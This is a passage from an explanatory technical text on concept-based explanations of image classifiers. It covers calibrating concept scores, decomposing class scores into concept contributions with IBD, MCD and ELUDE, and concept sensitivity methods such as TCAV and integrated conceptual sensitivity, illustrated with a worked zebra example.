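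However, a result near zero is ambiguous. A picture of a lawn with activations (0, 0, 7, 0) gets 0 because it has neither property, and a picture with activations (4, 2, 0, 0) gets 0 because the two properties cancel out. To measure both properties, one has to fit all the concepts to the activation vector together.

### Why a raw score means little

Activations after a ReLU layer and the entries of a SeVec are never negative, so the cosine between an activation vector and a SeVec is always between 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.62 for hooves is not good evidence on its own, because a picture that activates all four units equally, with (1, 1, 1, 1), has a cosine of 0.7.

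Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) explain in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that if all the activation vectors lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, all concept directions point that way too. In a ResNet18 given pictures of seven kinds of object, they found an average cosine of about 0.74 between activation vectors of pictures showing different kinds. After adjusting for how similar pictures of the same kind were to each other, the figure was 0.94, where 1 would mean no difference between kinds.

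Their solution is to whiten the layer, which centres the activations, gives them equal spread and removes the correlations between units. Whitening reduced the average cosine between different kinds of object to 0.05. The method also rotates the layer so that each chosen concept lies along one axis. It requires further training, though accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. It also replaces part of the network, so the whitened network is not the one that made the original decision. To explain an existing decision, it is safer to leave the network unchanged and adjust how one interprets the scores.

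### Centring

The easiest adjustment is to subtract the average activation vector of a reference set of pictures. Suppose that average is (1, 1, 3, 1). The zebra picture becomes (2, 1, 1, 0), and its scores change as follows:

| Concept | Raw score | Average picture's score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hooves | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Grass | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Grass falls from first place to last because the average picture has a high grass score. A score can now be negative, which means it is lower than usual. For example, the picture with four equal activations now gets 0 for hooves and −2 for grass.

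Centring subtracts the same number from all of a concept's scores, so it doesn't change how pictures rank on that concept. It also doesn't account for how widely the scores vary. A centred score of 2 is unusually high if most pictures score within 0.5 of the average, but not if they often differ from it by 5.

### Ranking against other pictures

A percentile accounts for spread. If the zebra picture has a stripes score of 3 and 970 of 1,000 reference pictures score lower, it is at the 97th percentile. Chen and colleagues used percentiles to follow single pictures through the layers because most raw scores were close to zero. With whitening in an early layer, a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed", and in deeper layers the order reversed. The early "airplane" direction responded to blue backgrounds, so the high rank fit the picture's color, but the label "airplane"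 was misleading.

Whether a percentile indicates that a concept is present depends on how common the concept is in the reference set. If only 10 of the 1,000 reference pictures contain stripes, a perfect stripes vector would rank those 10 highest, so a picture at the 97th percentile would have no stripes. If 400 contain grass and the grass vector is also perfect, a picture at the 65th percentile would contain grass.

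### Calibrated thresholds

With labelled pictures, one can estimate directly which scores indicate that a concept is present. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) models the scores of examples with and without the concept as two bell curves and takes the point where the curves cross as the best threshold.

Suppose stripes scores average 4 in pictures with stripes and 1 in pictures without, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The curves cross at 2.5, so the zebra picture's score of 3 passes the threshold. At 3, the curve for striped pictures is about 4.5 times as high as the other. If half of all pictures are striped, this gives an 82% probability of stripes. If only one picture in 20 is striped, the probability is 19%, and the threshold that minimises errors rises to about 3.5. A threshold set on a balanced collection will therefore detect rare concepts too often.

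Real scores can overlap more than in this example. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied transformers in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. These networks divide a picture into patches or a text into word fragments, called tokens, and each token has its own activation vector. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored higher than 98% of tokens from inputs without it. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the tokens on the dog had fairly high scores for "person", though the photo contained no person.

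Goldberg and colleagues got better results by using only the highest token score in each picture, with a separate threshold for each concept. On COCO, a collection of everyday photos, this detector reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging the scores of all tokens. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the pictures with the concept and raises few false alarms. Averaging can hide small objects. If one of 49 grid cells has a stripes score of 9.8 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.2.

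The highest score is therefore good for detecting a concept, but the average is needed to explain the class score in networks that average before the last layer. Thresholds also require labelled pictures of every concept, and these should be different from the pictures used to make the vectors.

### When an accurate threshold detects something else

A threshold can work well even if the vector partly represents something other than the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with 148 kinds of object in ResNet50. For "horse", for example, they trained an ordinary classifier vector. They then collected pictures without horses that the classifier had wrongly labelled as "horse", and trained a second vector to separate these from other pictures without horses.

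The second kind of vector was made without any examples of its concept, yet it detected the concept with 74% accuracy on average. The ordinary vectors reached 81%, and guessing would give 50%. The average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy comes from features that merely tend to accompany the concept. That may be somewhat too strong, since a cow mistaken for a horse has legs and fur, which are part of what a horse looks like. But the result shows that an input can score high for "horse" without containing one.

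In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) examined a network that recognises individual gorillas. They trained a vector for sex and drew a heatmap of what made one picture score as female. The heatmap was bright on the gorilla's face and body, but also on the infant she was nursing. The label was correct, but a picture of a female without an infant might score lower even though she is also female.

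### Naming the texture and material of one picture

Gu and Tresp used SeVecs to explain seven individual predictions of an image classifier. For each picture, they picked one of their 47 textures and one of their 10 materials:

| Prediction | Texture | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Stone wall | cracked | stone |
| Water bottle | crystalline | glass |
| Picket fence | grooved | wood |
| Bath towel | knitted | fabric |
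| Strawberry | bumpy | foliage |
| Dalmatian | freckled | plastic |
| Streetcar | porous | metal |

Most of the words fit, even though the network had not been trained to name textures or materials. But seven examples are too few to establish an error rate. The table also omits the scores and the second-best words, so we can't tell whether "stone" scored far above the next word or only slightly above it.

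Gu and Tresp mark "plastic" for the dalmatian as inappropriate, and also "porous" for the streetcar, because none of the 47 textures describes a whole streetcar. A procedure that always picks the most similar concept returns a word even when nothing in the dictionary fits. In the four-unit example, if the dictionary contained only stripes and hooves, the procedure would label a lawn with activations (0.5, 0, 6, 0) as striped, because its stripes score of 0.5 is higher than its hooves score of 0.3.

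A threshold for each concept would allow the answer "none of these". With the stripes threshold of 2.5, the lawn would get no label if its hooves score was also below the hooves threshold. The thresholds should come from pictures like the ones being explained, because close-ups of materials, for instance, are little guide to how high a dog normally scores on "plastic".

Uncentred cosines may make forced choices worse. The picture with four equal activations had a higher cosine with hooves than with stripes or grass because the hooves vector spreads over two units. A SeVec with large entries for many commonly active units would have the same advantage. If "plastic" is such a vector, it could have the highest cosine whenever nothing in the dictionary fits. Comparing centred scores or percentiles would be a simple check.

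The choice of concept dictionary can change an explanation even when every concept in it seems reasonable. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the same scene classifier with concepts from two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For the class "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. These explanations describe a whole class, but the same can happen when explaining the decision on a single image.

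The choice of collection matters even when the concepts have the same names. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts from each of two collections, and the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well within their own collections. The researchers recommend using a collection similar to the network's training data.

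A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a suitable word, but long explanations are hard to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised about 72% of the concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 57% when it used 32. Most preferred explanations with at most 32 concepts. A sensible compromise is to search a large dictionary but show only the few concepts that clearly exceed their thresholds.

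### Encoded but not used

Even a well-calibrated score shows only that the layer encodes a concept, and even an untrained network can encode one. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. In a second dataset, it could identify shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. These networks had not learned any task, but random calculations preserve much of the picture. Trained networks can also encode properties they do not need, such as the bar colours in the experiment by Schrouff and colleagues.

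A concept can also influence a decision too weakly to change it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested two models that answer questions about pictures, using 355 pairs of scenes with a worker either near an excavator or far from it. Given the activations for one near scene and one far scene, a classifier would rank them correctly 82% of the time for one model and 91% for the other. Yet the models called 74% and 100% of the far scenes hazardous, so a high score for "far away" would have been accurate without explaining the answer. Distance had some effect, since the near scene usually got the higher hazard score, but the presence of a worker mattered 2.4 and 3.2 times as much.

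Changing the activations provides stronger evidence that a network uses a concept. When Nolting and colleagues moved the gorilla network's activations along the sex direction, a significant fraction of its closest matches changed to gorillas of the opposite sex.

Gu and Tresp's scores are not enough to support their claim that the network predicts "stone wall" because the object is cracked and made of stone. The similarity between an activation vector and a SeVec does not depend on any of the later layers. Replacing the weights in those layers with random ones would probably change the prediction, but the picture would still score as "cracked" and "stone". In the zebra picture, grass has the highest raw score, but it adds nothing to the zebra score if the zebra class gives the third unit a weight of zero.

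## Splitting a class score into concept contributions

Turning projection scores into contributions requires the class weights. This is easiest when the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear last layer.

Suppose the zebra class has the weight vector w = (2.2, 1.6, 0, 0.5) and a constant of zero. With the activation vector a = (3, 2, 4, 1), the score is 6.6 + 3.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 10.3. These four terms explain the score exactly, but each one corresponds to a unit, so we still need to regroup them by concept.

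### Writing the class weights as a sum of concepts

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), the method of Zhou and colleagues introduced earlier, starts with the class weights and leaves the picture for later. It writes w as a weighted sum of semantic vectors q₁, q₂ and so on, plus a remainder r:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The weights s minimize the length of r, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. Zhou and colleagues also require each weight to be positive, because they consider the negation of a concept harder to understand than the concept itself. They want the list of concepts to be short, so they build it greedily. At each step they try adding each concept in the dictionary, refitting all the weights each time, and keep the one that leaves the shortest r.

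The running example needs two steps. The dictionary contains stripes (1, 0, 0, 0), hooves (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and grass (0, 0, 1, 0).

| Step | Weight of hooves | Weight of stripes | Remainder | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (2.2, 1.6, 0, 0.5) | 2.77 |
| Add hooves | 2.6 | | (0.64, −0.48, 0, 0.5) | 0.94 |
| Add stripes | 2 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.50 |

Hooves comes first because stripes alone would leave a longer remainder, of length 1.68. The weight of hooves drops from 2.6 to 2 once stripes is added, because stripes accounts for part of what hooves had covered. Grass is never added because no positive amount of it would shorten the remainder.

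The second half of the method is to take the dot product of both sides with a:

w · a = s₁(q₁ · a) + s₂(q₂ · a) + … + sₙ(qₙ · a) + r · a

Each term is a concept's weight times its projection score, and the last one is the residual.

| Concept | Weight | Projection score | Contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 29% |
| Hooves | 2 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 66% |
| Grass | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
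| Residual | | | 0.5 | 5% |
| Total | | | 10.3 | 100% |

Grass has the highest projection score and contributes nothing.

The total is exact because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, and because r is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. It would be exact even if the semantic vectors were random or misnamed, so although it accounts for the whole score, it is no evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

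The fit uses only the class weights, so a concept missing from the class's list can't appear in the explanation of any picture, however prominent it is there. A short remainder can also still produce a large residual. If the fourth activation were 100 instead of 1, the same remainder would contribute 50 to a score of 59.8.

### IBD on real pictures

Zhou and colleagues took their concepts from Broden, which labels concepts pixel by pixel. They left out its colours and materials and kept only objects and object parts with at least 10 pictures each, which gave 660 concepts and about 30,000 pictures. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to detect it at single positions of the last convolutional layer's grid, with 20 negative examples for every positive one. In five further rounds, they added negative examples that were hard for the classifier. They then subtracted the mean from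 the classifier's weights and scaled the result to length 1.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, points out that this is essentially how a concept activation vector is computed. IBD's vectors, however, must come from the layer just before the class scores, because IBD builds the class weights out of them.

The main illustration in the paper is a picture that the network labelled "topiary garden":

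| Concept | Share |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 20.99% |
| Palm | 7.57% |
| Tail | 6.60% |
| Brush | 5.72% |
| Sculpture | 5.17% |
| Sheep | 4.53% |
| Flower | 3.44% |
| Residual | 45.97% |

The figures add up to 99.99%, so these seven concepts and the residual are the whole explanation. Hedge, sculpture and flower are easy to accept. Tail and sheep make sense if the network has learned that gardeners often clip topiary into animals, but they could also be the nearest available names for some rounded, leafy texture. The percentages can't distinguish between these two readings. To do that, one would have to look at where in the image each concept responds, using the concept maps that IBD also draws, or at other pictures that score high on the same vector.

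The decomposition can also show how networks differ. All four networks in the study relied on "shoe" for the class "shoe shop", but VGG16 also gave weight to "boot" and "price tag", and AlexNet to "glass" and "check-in desk". Two networks mislabelled a picture of a recreation room with a table covered in playing cards. ResNet18 labelled it an art school, with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 labelled it a cafeteria, with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". In both cases, the contributions suggest how the cards could have misled the network, which the wrong label alone would not.

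### When a concept is missing from the dictionary

Suppose nobody had collected pictures of hooves. The best fit to the zebra weights is then 2.2 times the stripes vector, and the remainder is (0, 1.6, 0, 0.5). Stripes now contributes 2.2 × 3 = 6.6, and the residual is 3.7. The contribution of stripes has more than doubled, although the network, the picture and the stripes vector are unchanged. If stripes were missing instead, hooves would contribute 2.6 × 3.4 = 8.84, with a residual of 1.46.

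In both cases, the remaining concept receives part of the missing concept's contribution because their vectors overlap, and the rest goes to the residual. The residual can therefore reveal a gap in the dictionary, but not reliably. When stripes are left out, it is only 14% of the score, and a reader could easily conclude that hooves explain nearly everything. It is useful to repeat the fit with each of the main concepts left out in turn. If a contribution changes as much as it does here, the explanation should give a range for it.

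A bigger dictionary helps only if it contains the right vectors. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) applies the same idea to the input itself. The method writes a picture as a sum of a few dictionary elements plus a remainder, so the network still receives exactly the original picture, and then attributes the prediction to the elements. For handwritten digits, a dictionary of 800 strokes learned from the data left a mean squared error of 0.017, while a dictionary of about 10,000 standard striped patches, in fixed positions, sizes and orientations, left 0.032.

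A large enough dictionary can reduce the residual to zero without explaining anything. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) notes that IBD-style vectors may be too few or too many to form a basis for feature space. ResNet18 has 512 units in its last layer before the class scores. If negative weights and long lists were allowed, any 512 vectors, even random ones, could reproduce any class weights exactly, provided that none was a linear combination of the others. Allowing only a few positive weights prevents this, which is a better argument for the restriction than readability.

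### Two exact answers for the same picture

IBD divides the class weights among the concepts, while *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) divides the activation vector. It writes a as a sum of parts, one for each concept and one for everything outside the concepts, and takes the dot product of each part with w. The contributions again add up to the class score, apart from the constant.

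In the running example, the activation vector (3, 2, 4, 1) is 1.5 times stripes, plus 2.5 times hooves, plus 4 times grass, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 0, 1). The dot product of w with the stripes vector is 2.2, and with the hooves vector it is 2.6, so stripes contributes 1.5 × 2.2 = 3.3 and hooves contributes 2.5 × 2.6 = 6.5. Grass still contributes 0 and the residual is still 0.5. The total is again 10.3, but IBD gave 3.0 for stripes and 6.8 for hooves.

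To see where the difference comes from, we can split both vectors at once. The weights contain 1 of stripes and 2 of hooves, the activations contain 1.5 and 2.5, and the dot product of the two semantic vectors is 0.6. Multiplying everything out gives four terms:

| Part of the weights | Part of the activations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Stripes | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Hooves | Hooves | 2 × 2.5 = 5.0 |
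| Stripes | Hooves | 1 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 |
| Hooves | Stripes | 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

The first two terms clearly belong to one concept each. The other two, 3.3 in total, exist only because the vectors overlap, and each involves both concepts. IBD credits each of these terms to the concept in the weights, and the other method credits it to the concept in the activations. Splitting each term equally between the two concepts would also be exact, with 3.15 for stripes and 6.65 for hooves. Nothing in the network favours one of these splits over the others.

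If the vectors were perpendicular, the mixed terms would be zero and all the methods would give the same result. Removing from the hooves vector whatever it shares with stripes makes the two perpendicular and leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). Stripes then contributes 6.6 and the new direction 3.2. But if the overlap is removed from the stripes vector instead, hooves contributes 8.84 and the altered stripes direction 0.96. The result therefore depends on which vector is altered, and an altered vector no longer represents exactly the concept it is named after.

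Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, avoid the problem by searching for perpendicular groups of directions from the start. They prove that if the activations point exactly the way the class favours, no group can receive a negative contribution. They also adapt their method to IBD's vectors, but note that the guarantee is then lost. For example, if a and w are both (1, 2, 0, 0), every active unit raises the score, which is 5. Yet an ordinary least-squares fit gives hooves 5.5 and stripes −0.5, because the hooves term overshoots and the stripes term offsets the excess. The directions found by their original method have no names, so somebody has to interpret them afterwards.

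With named concepts, the type of semantic vector is a reasonable guide to which split to use. Dividing the activations treats the vectors as components that add up to a. This suits difference-of-means and pattern-based vectors, which describe how a concept changes the activations. Dividing the weights treats each vector as a detector whose output feeds the class score, which suits classifier vectors such as those in IBD. It is also sensible to compute both splits and treat the gap between them as a minimum uncertainty. In the example, the gap is 0.3 points, which doesn't change the ranking.

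### What a residual of 65.9% means

Zhou and colleagues don't define their mean residual of 65.9% on ResNet50. It could be an average over many pictures of the residual's share of a total, since the topiary example lists the residual and the contributions as shares of one total. It could also be a comparison between the length of r and the length of w, since they call it the "magnitude of the residual" and infer from it that most of the network's behaviour is "orthogonal to the explained concepts".

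The two measures can differ a great deal:

| Dictionary | Residual as a share of the score | Length of r as a share of the length of w |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, hooves and grass | 5% | 18% |
| Stripes and grass | 36% | 61% |

If 65.9% is a share of the score, the named concepts account for about a third of an average score. If it is a ratio of lengths, they account for more. The remainder is perpendicular to the fitted part of w, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of w. The remainder would then make up 0.659², or 43%, of that total and the concepts 57%, so it would no longer follow that most of the behaviour lies outside the concepts. The published code, CSAILVision's *IBD*, can load other models, so anyone who relies on the figure could compute both the share of the score and the ratio of lengths.

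On either reading, a large part of the typical explanation is not assigned to any named concept, which limits what we can conclude about a single picture. In the topiary example, hedge is the largest named contribution at 21%, but the residual is more than twice as large. If a single unnamed property accounted for half of the residual, it would contribute more than hedge. We can therefore say that hedge was the strongest of the named concepts, but not that the network recognised the garden mainly by its hedges.

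Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the residual. The dictionary may lack a concept, or the network may rely on features that correspond to no human concept, in which case even a vast dictionary would leave a residual. Their set-up suggests other reasons, since they excluded colours, materials and textures, allowed only positive weights, and stopped after a few concepts. Part of any error in a semantic vector also ends up in the residual.

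The residual can still be statistically related to the named concepts. In the example, the residual (0, 0, 0, 0.5) is perpendicular to the hooves vector, but if pictures with hooves usually activate the fourth unit too, the residual will usually rise when hooves appear. The same problem affects concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a list of concepts and then compute the class from them. Designers often add a residual channel to these models because the list is incomplete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that this channel improves predictions but can make correcting a concept by hand less effective. The paper's method therefore also updates the residual when a user corrects a concept that is statistically related to it.

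### Evidence against a class

Requiring positive weights can also hide evidence against a class. Suppose the weights for "horse" are (0.2, 1.6, 0, 0.5). The zebra picture then has a horse score of 0.6 + 3.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 4.3. With negative weights allowed, the fit is 2 times the hooves vector minus the stripes vector. Hooves contributes 6.8, stripes −3.0 and the residual 0.5, so the stripes count as evidence against "horse".

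With positive weights only, stripes can't enter the list. Hooves gets a weight of 1.4 and contributes 4.76, leaving a residual of −0.46. This result omits the main reason the horse score is low and understates the effect of hooves. The residual is small because positive and negative parts cancel in this picture, which makes the result look more complete than it is. The remainder vector is still 56% as long as the vector of horse weights.

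Evidence against competing classes matters because people usually want to know why the network chose one label over another. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) therefore adds each concept's support for the predicted class to its suppression of a chosen alternative. In the example, stripes adds 3.0 points to the zebra score and removes 3.0 from the horse score, which accounts for the whole difference between the two scores (10.3 − 4.3 = 6.0). Hooves makes the largest contribution to the zebra score, 6.8 points, but accounts for none of the difference because it adds the same amount to the horse score.

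The same paper explains predictions of "beagle" in this way. One of its concepts was important in general, but whether it worked mainly by supporting "beagle" depended on which breed "beagle" was compared with. That role was clearer against "ridgeback" than against "foxhound", a breed much more like a beagle.

To compare two classes, it is better to subtract their weights first and then decompose the difference. In the example, the difference is (2, 0, 0, 0), or 2 times stripes, so stripes contribute the full 6.0 points. Subtracting two positive-only explanations instead would wrongly make hooves appear to favour the zebra by 6.8 − 4.76 = 2.04 points.

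### ELUDE: negative weights and an unlabelled subspace

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, allow negative weights and try to make the unlabelled part smaller and easier to study. (The name stands for "Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled Decomposition".) Their method does not decompose the class weights. It trains a second, simpler model to predict which class the network will choose:

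1. Collect pictures in which people have marked each concept as present (1) or absent (0). Train a linear model to predict the network's chosen class from these labels alone, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
2. Keep that model fixed. Add a second linear model that uses the network's activations, but only through a small number r of directions, and train it to correct the first.

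The concept part must be fitted first. If both parts were trained together, the second could copy the network's last layer, and the concepts would get no weight. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) likewise fits a predictor to the residual only after freezing the concept part, so the concept contributions don't depend on the residual and users can switch the residual off to see how well the concepts do alone.

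For a ResNet18 that sorts scenes into indoor and outdoor, six of the 112 available concepts were enough for a simple model to choose the same class as the network for 95.7% of pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues reached 97.7% with a linear model that used all the activations, which was the most one could expect. The six-concept model's weights towards "outdoor" were +2.14 for sky, +1.44 for tree and +0.87 for building, and −1.59 for floor, −1.32 for wall and −0.61 for ceiling. A picture with sky, a tree and a building gets 4.45 points for "outdoor" before the constant is added.

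With 16 scene categories, agreement fell to 46.2%, against a maximum of 78.0%, even with 29 concepts. For seven of the categories, the concept model never agreed with the network. Adding four unlabelled directions raised overall agreement above 70%, and adding eight raised it above 75%. Some of these directions looked nameable, such as one that responded most to castle-like buildings. A person can name such a direction and add it to the dictionary. This is harder with IBD's residual, which is a different vector for each of the 365 scene classes.

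ELUDE's percentages are not comparable with IBD's because they measure how often two models choose the same class, while IBD's measure how much of a score or weight vector the concepts cover. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the two in a footnote, where they also cite 65.9% as the share that IBD explains, when it is the share that IBD leaves unexplained.

Negative weights make ELUDE's explanations more informative about competing classes. They can show, for example, that sky counts against indoor categories, which IBD could not express. But ELUDE's contributions add up to the simpler model's score rather than exactly to the network's, and the simpler model can choose the same class for different reasons. ELUDE also needs labels for the picture it explains, and it treats every instance of a concept alike. A strip of sky behind a roof gets the same 2.14 points as a sky that fills the picture,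 even if the network responds to them very differently.

A test on bird pictures suggests that yes-or-no labels lose a lot of information. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a concept bottleneck model that computes the species from 112 attributes, such as the colour of the throat. ELUDE used attributes from the same collection, so its dictionary wasn't missing any. Yet the true attribute labels predicted only 29.4% of the model's choices, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18. The model depends on the exact strength of each attribute's activation, which seems to carry information beyond the attribute's name. Adding eight directions raised the share of choices predicted to more than 80%.

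For a single decision by a network with a linear last layer, IBD's split is the better starting point because it divides the actual score. The arithmetic also works with negative weights, and a penalty on the number of concepts can keep the list short. However, overlapping vectors can then receive large weights of opposite sign that mostly cancel, as hooves and stripes did on a small scale in the case with a score of 5. ELUDE is more useful for finding out what the dictionary lacks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed to offer both, whose output scores split exactly into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual.

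## Computing contributions when later layers are nonlinear

Splitting a class score with one dot product works only at the layer just before the class scores. At an earlier layer, no fixed weight vector w describes what the rest of the network does. Slightly more stripe might raise the zebra score a lot in one picture and not at all in another. A concept's contribution therefore depends on how much of the concept the picture contains and on how the network responds to it. We have to measure that response separately for each picture.

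### Sensitivity

Let h(a) be the class score as a function of the activation vector at the chosen layer, and let v be a semantic vector of length 1. Kim and colleagues measure the response with a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activation vector moves along v:

S = limit of (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε as ε shrinks to zero = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each unit's activation. S is the sensitivity of one picture's class score to one concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive.

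Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues train many vectors for the same concept, typically 500, each against different random pictures. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the published code instead compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures.

With a linear last layer, the gradient is w for every picture. In the running example, the zebra class has w = (2.2, 1.6, 0, 0.5), so its sensitivity is 2.2 to stripes, 2.6 to hooves and 0 to grass. These numbers are the same for pictures of a zebra, a lawn and a fire engine, so they can't explain any one decision. A single vector's sensitivity at this layer has the same sign for every picture, so its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and even a sensitivity of 0.001 would give a score of 1.

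In a nonlinear network, sensitivity varies between pictures, but like the pixel gradient, it fails where the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is min(z, 1), where z is the concept's projection score. At z = 3, the concept produces the entire score of 1, but the sensitivity is zero. At z = 0.1, the concept produces a score of only 0.1, but the sensitivity is 1.

The TCAV score counts only positive sensitivities, so it treats the picture with z = 3 as if the concept had lowered the picture's score. The gradual score of Schnoor and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it takes the neutral value of 0.5 when the gradient is zero, and the concept would then appear to have no influence.

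### Adding up the change from a baseline

Schrouff and colleagues deal with this problem by applying integrated gradients to concepts instead of pixels. Let a′ be a baseline activation vector, and let g be the average of ∇h on the straight line from a′ to a. At each point on the line, the score changes at the rate ∇h · (a − a′), so the total change is

h(a) − h(a′) = g · (a − a′)

This has the same form as a linear score, with g in place of w and a − a′ in place of a. To find one concept's part, Schrouff and colleagues keep only the component of each vector along v. The result is Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS):

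ICS = (v · (a − a′)) × (v · g)

The first factor is the change in the concept's projection score from the baseline. The second is the average sensitivity along the line. In the saturating example with a baseline of 0, the projection score rises by 3. The slope is 1 over the first third of the line and 0 over the rest, so the average sensitivity is 1/3. ICS is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole score. Schrouff and colleagues estimate the average from 50 points on the line. They also apply the formula to the class probability instead of the score, so an ICS of 0.3 means a contribution of 30 percentage points.

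In an example with several concepts, suppose a later layer caps the zebra score at 5.15, half of the 10.3 that the zebra picture would otherwise get. At the picture, the score's sensitivity to every concept is then zero. If all baseline activations are zero, the score rises over the first half of the line from the baseline to the picture and stays flat over the second, so g is half of w.

| Concept | Change in projection score | Average sensitivity | ICS | Exact split |
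|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 1.1 | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| Hooves | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.42 | 3.25 |
| Grass | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual | | | | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 7.72 | 5.15 |

The ICS values add up to 7.72, well above the score. The stripes and hooves vectors overlap, and ICS counts the overlap in full for both, as if each concept were the only one in the dictionary. Without the cap, the values would be 6.6 for stripes and 8.84 for hooves, the same contributions each received in the linear case when the other was missing. The total can also be too low, because ICS has no residual for whatever the dictionary lacks.

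Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that ICS lacks completeness. Even a single concept's value has no guaranteed upper limit, though they rarely saw one exceed 1, the maximum possible probability.

The exact split in the last column is not part of their method, but it follows from the formula for the total change. We write a − a′ as a weighted sum of the semantic vectors plus a remainder, as when dividing an activation vector, and take the dot product of each part with g. These dot products add up to h(a) − h(a′) for any network and any baseline. The split is not unique, because we still have to choose how to divide the overlap.

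### Which baseline to use

A black or white picture may seem to contain no information, but the network can treat it differently. Schrouff and colleagues checked several such baselines on BARS, the collection of red and green bars described earlier, using the network that tells vertical bars from horizontal ones:

| Baseline | Predicted probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|
| Black picture | 62% |
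| White picture | 100% |
| Average of the pictures | 66% |
| Average of the activation vectors | 1–6%, depending on the layer |

The white picture is a poor reference for explaining why the network classifies a bar as vertical. The network already gives the white picture a 100% probability of being vertical, so there is no increase in probability to divide among the concepts.

Another option is to start from the nearest activation vector for which the network gives each answer 50%. For the last layer of a two-class network, this leads to a closed formula. Let z = w · a + b be the score and p the probability. The nearest such point lies straight back along w, so a − a′ = zw / |w|². The two factors of ICS are then

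- change in projection score: z(v · w) / |w|²
- average sensitivity: (v · w)(p − 0.5) / z

Multiplying them cancels z and leaves

ICS = (cosine of v and w)² × (p − 0.5)

This needs no averaging along a line, but it explains single pictures badly. The cosine depends only on the concept and the class, so every picture with the same probability gets the same contributions. If the zebra weights belonged to a two-class network, the squared cosines would be 0.63 for stripes and 0.88 for hooves. Any picture with a zebra probability of 0.9 would get 0.25 for stripes and 0.35 for hooves, even if it contained neither.

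The square also removes the sign. A concept that counts against the class gets a positive value in every picture with p above 0.5. In those pictures, the value reflects that the picture has less of the concept than the baseline, but a reader could easily think it means the concept supports the class.

The other two baselines are specific to a concept. The concept-forgetting baseline takes a fixed amount λ of the concept out of the activation vector:

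a′ = a − λv

The line from a′ to a now runs along v, so the whole change belongs to the concept:

ICS = h(a) − h(a′)

The ICS is how far the output falls when we remove the concept, so it depends on λ, the amount we remove. In the saturating example with z = 3, removing 1 leaves the score at 1 and gives an ICS of 0, while removing 3 gives an ICS of 1. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small λ makes every concept look unimportant and a large one makes every direction look relevant. If the class score is linear, a fixed λ gives every picture the same ICS, λ(w · v), which is the sensitivity multiplied by λ.

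The concept-occluding baseline moves the activation vector to the boundary between "present" and "absent" in the concept's classifier, so how far it moves depends on the picture. If the boundary for stripes is at a projection score of 2.5, the zebra picture with a score of 3 loses 0.5. Its uncapped zebra score falls by 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, which is the contribution of stripes. For a picture with a stripes score of 1, the contribution would be (1 − 2.5) × 2.2 = −3.3, because its lack of stripes lowers the zebra score relative to the boundary. If the boundary is accurate, this is the most useful of these baselines for determining whether a concept's presence mattered in one picture.

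However, removing a concept from the activations differs from removing it from the picture. Some altered activation vectors may not correspond to any picture. Schrouff and colleagues also moved activation vectors to the opposite side of the concept boundary. They found inputs that produced the altered vectors but looked identical to the originals, and the network's prediction did not change.

### Tests with known answers

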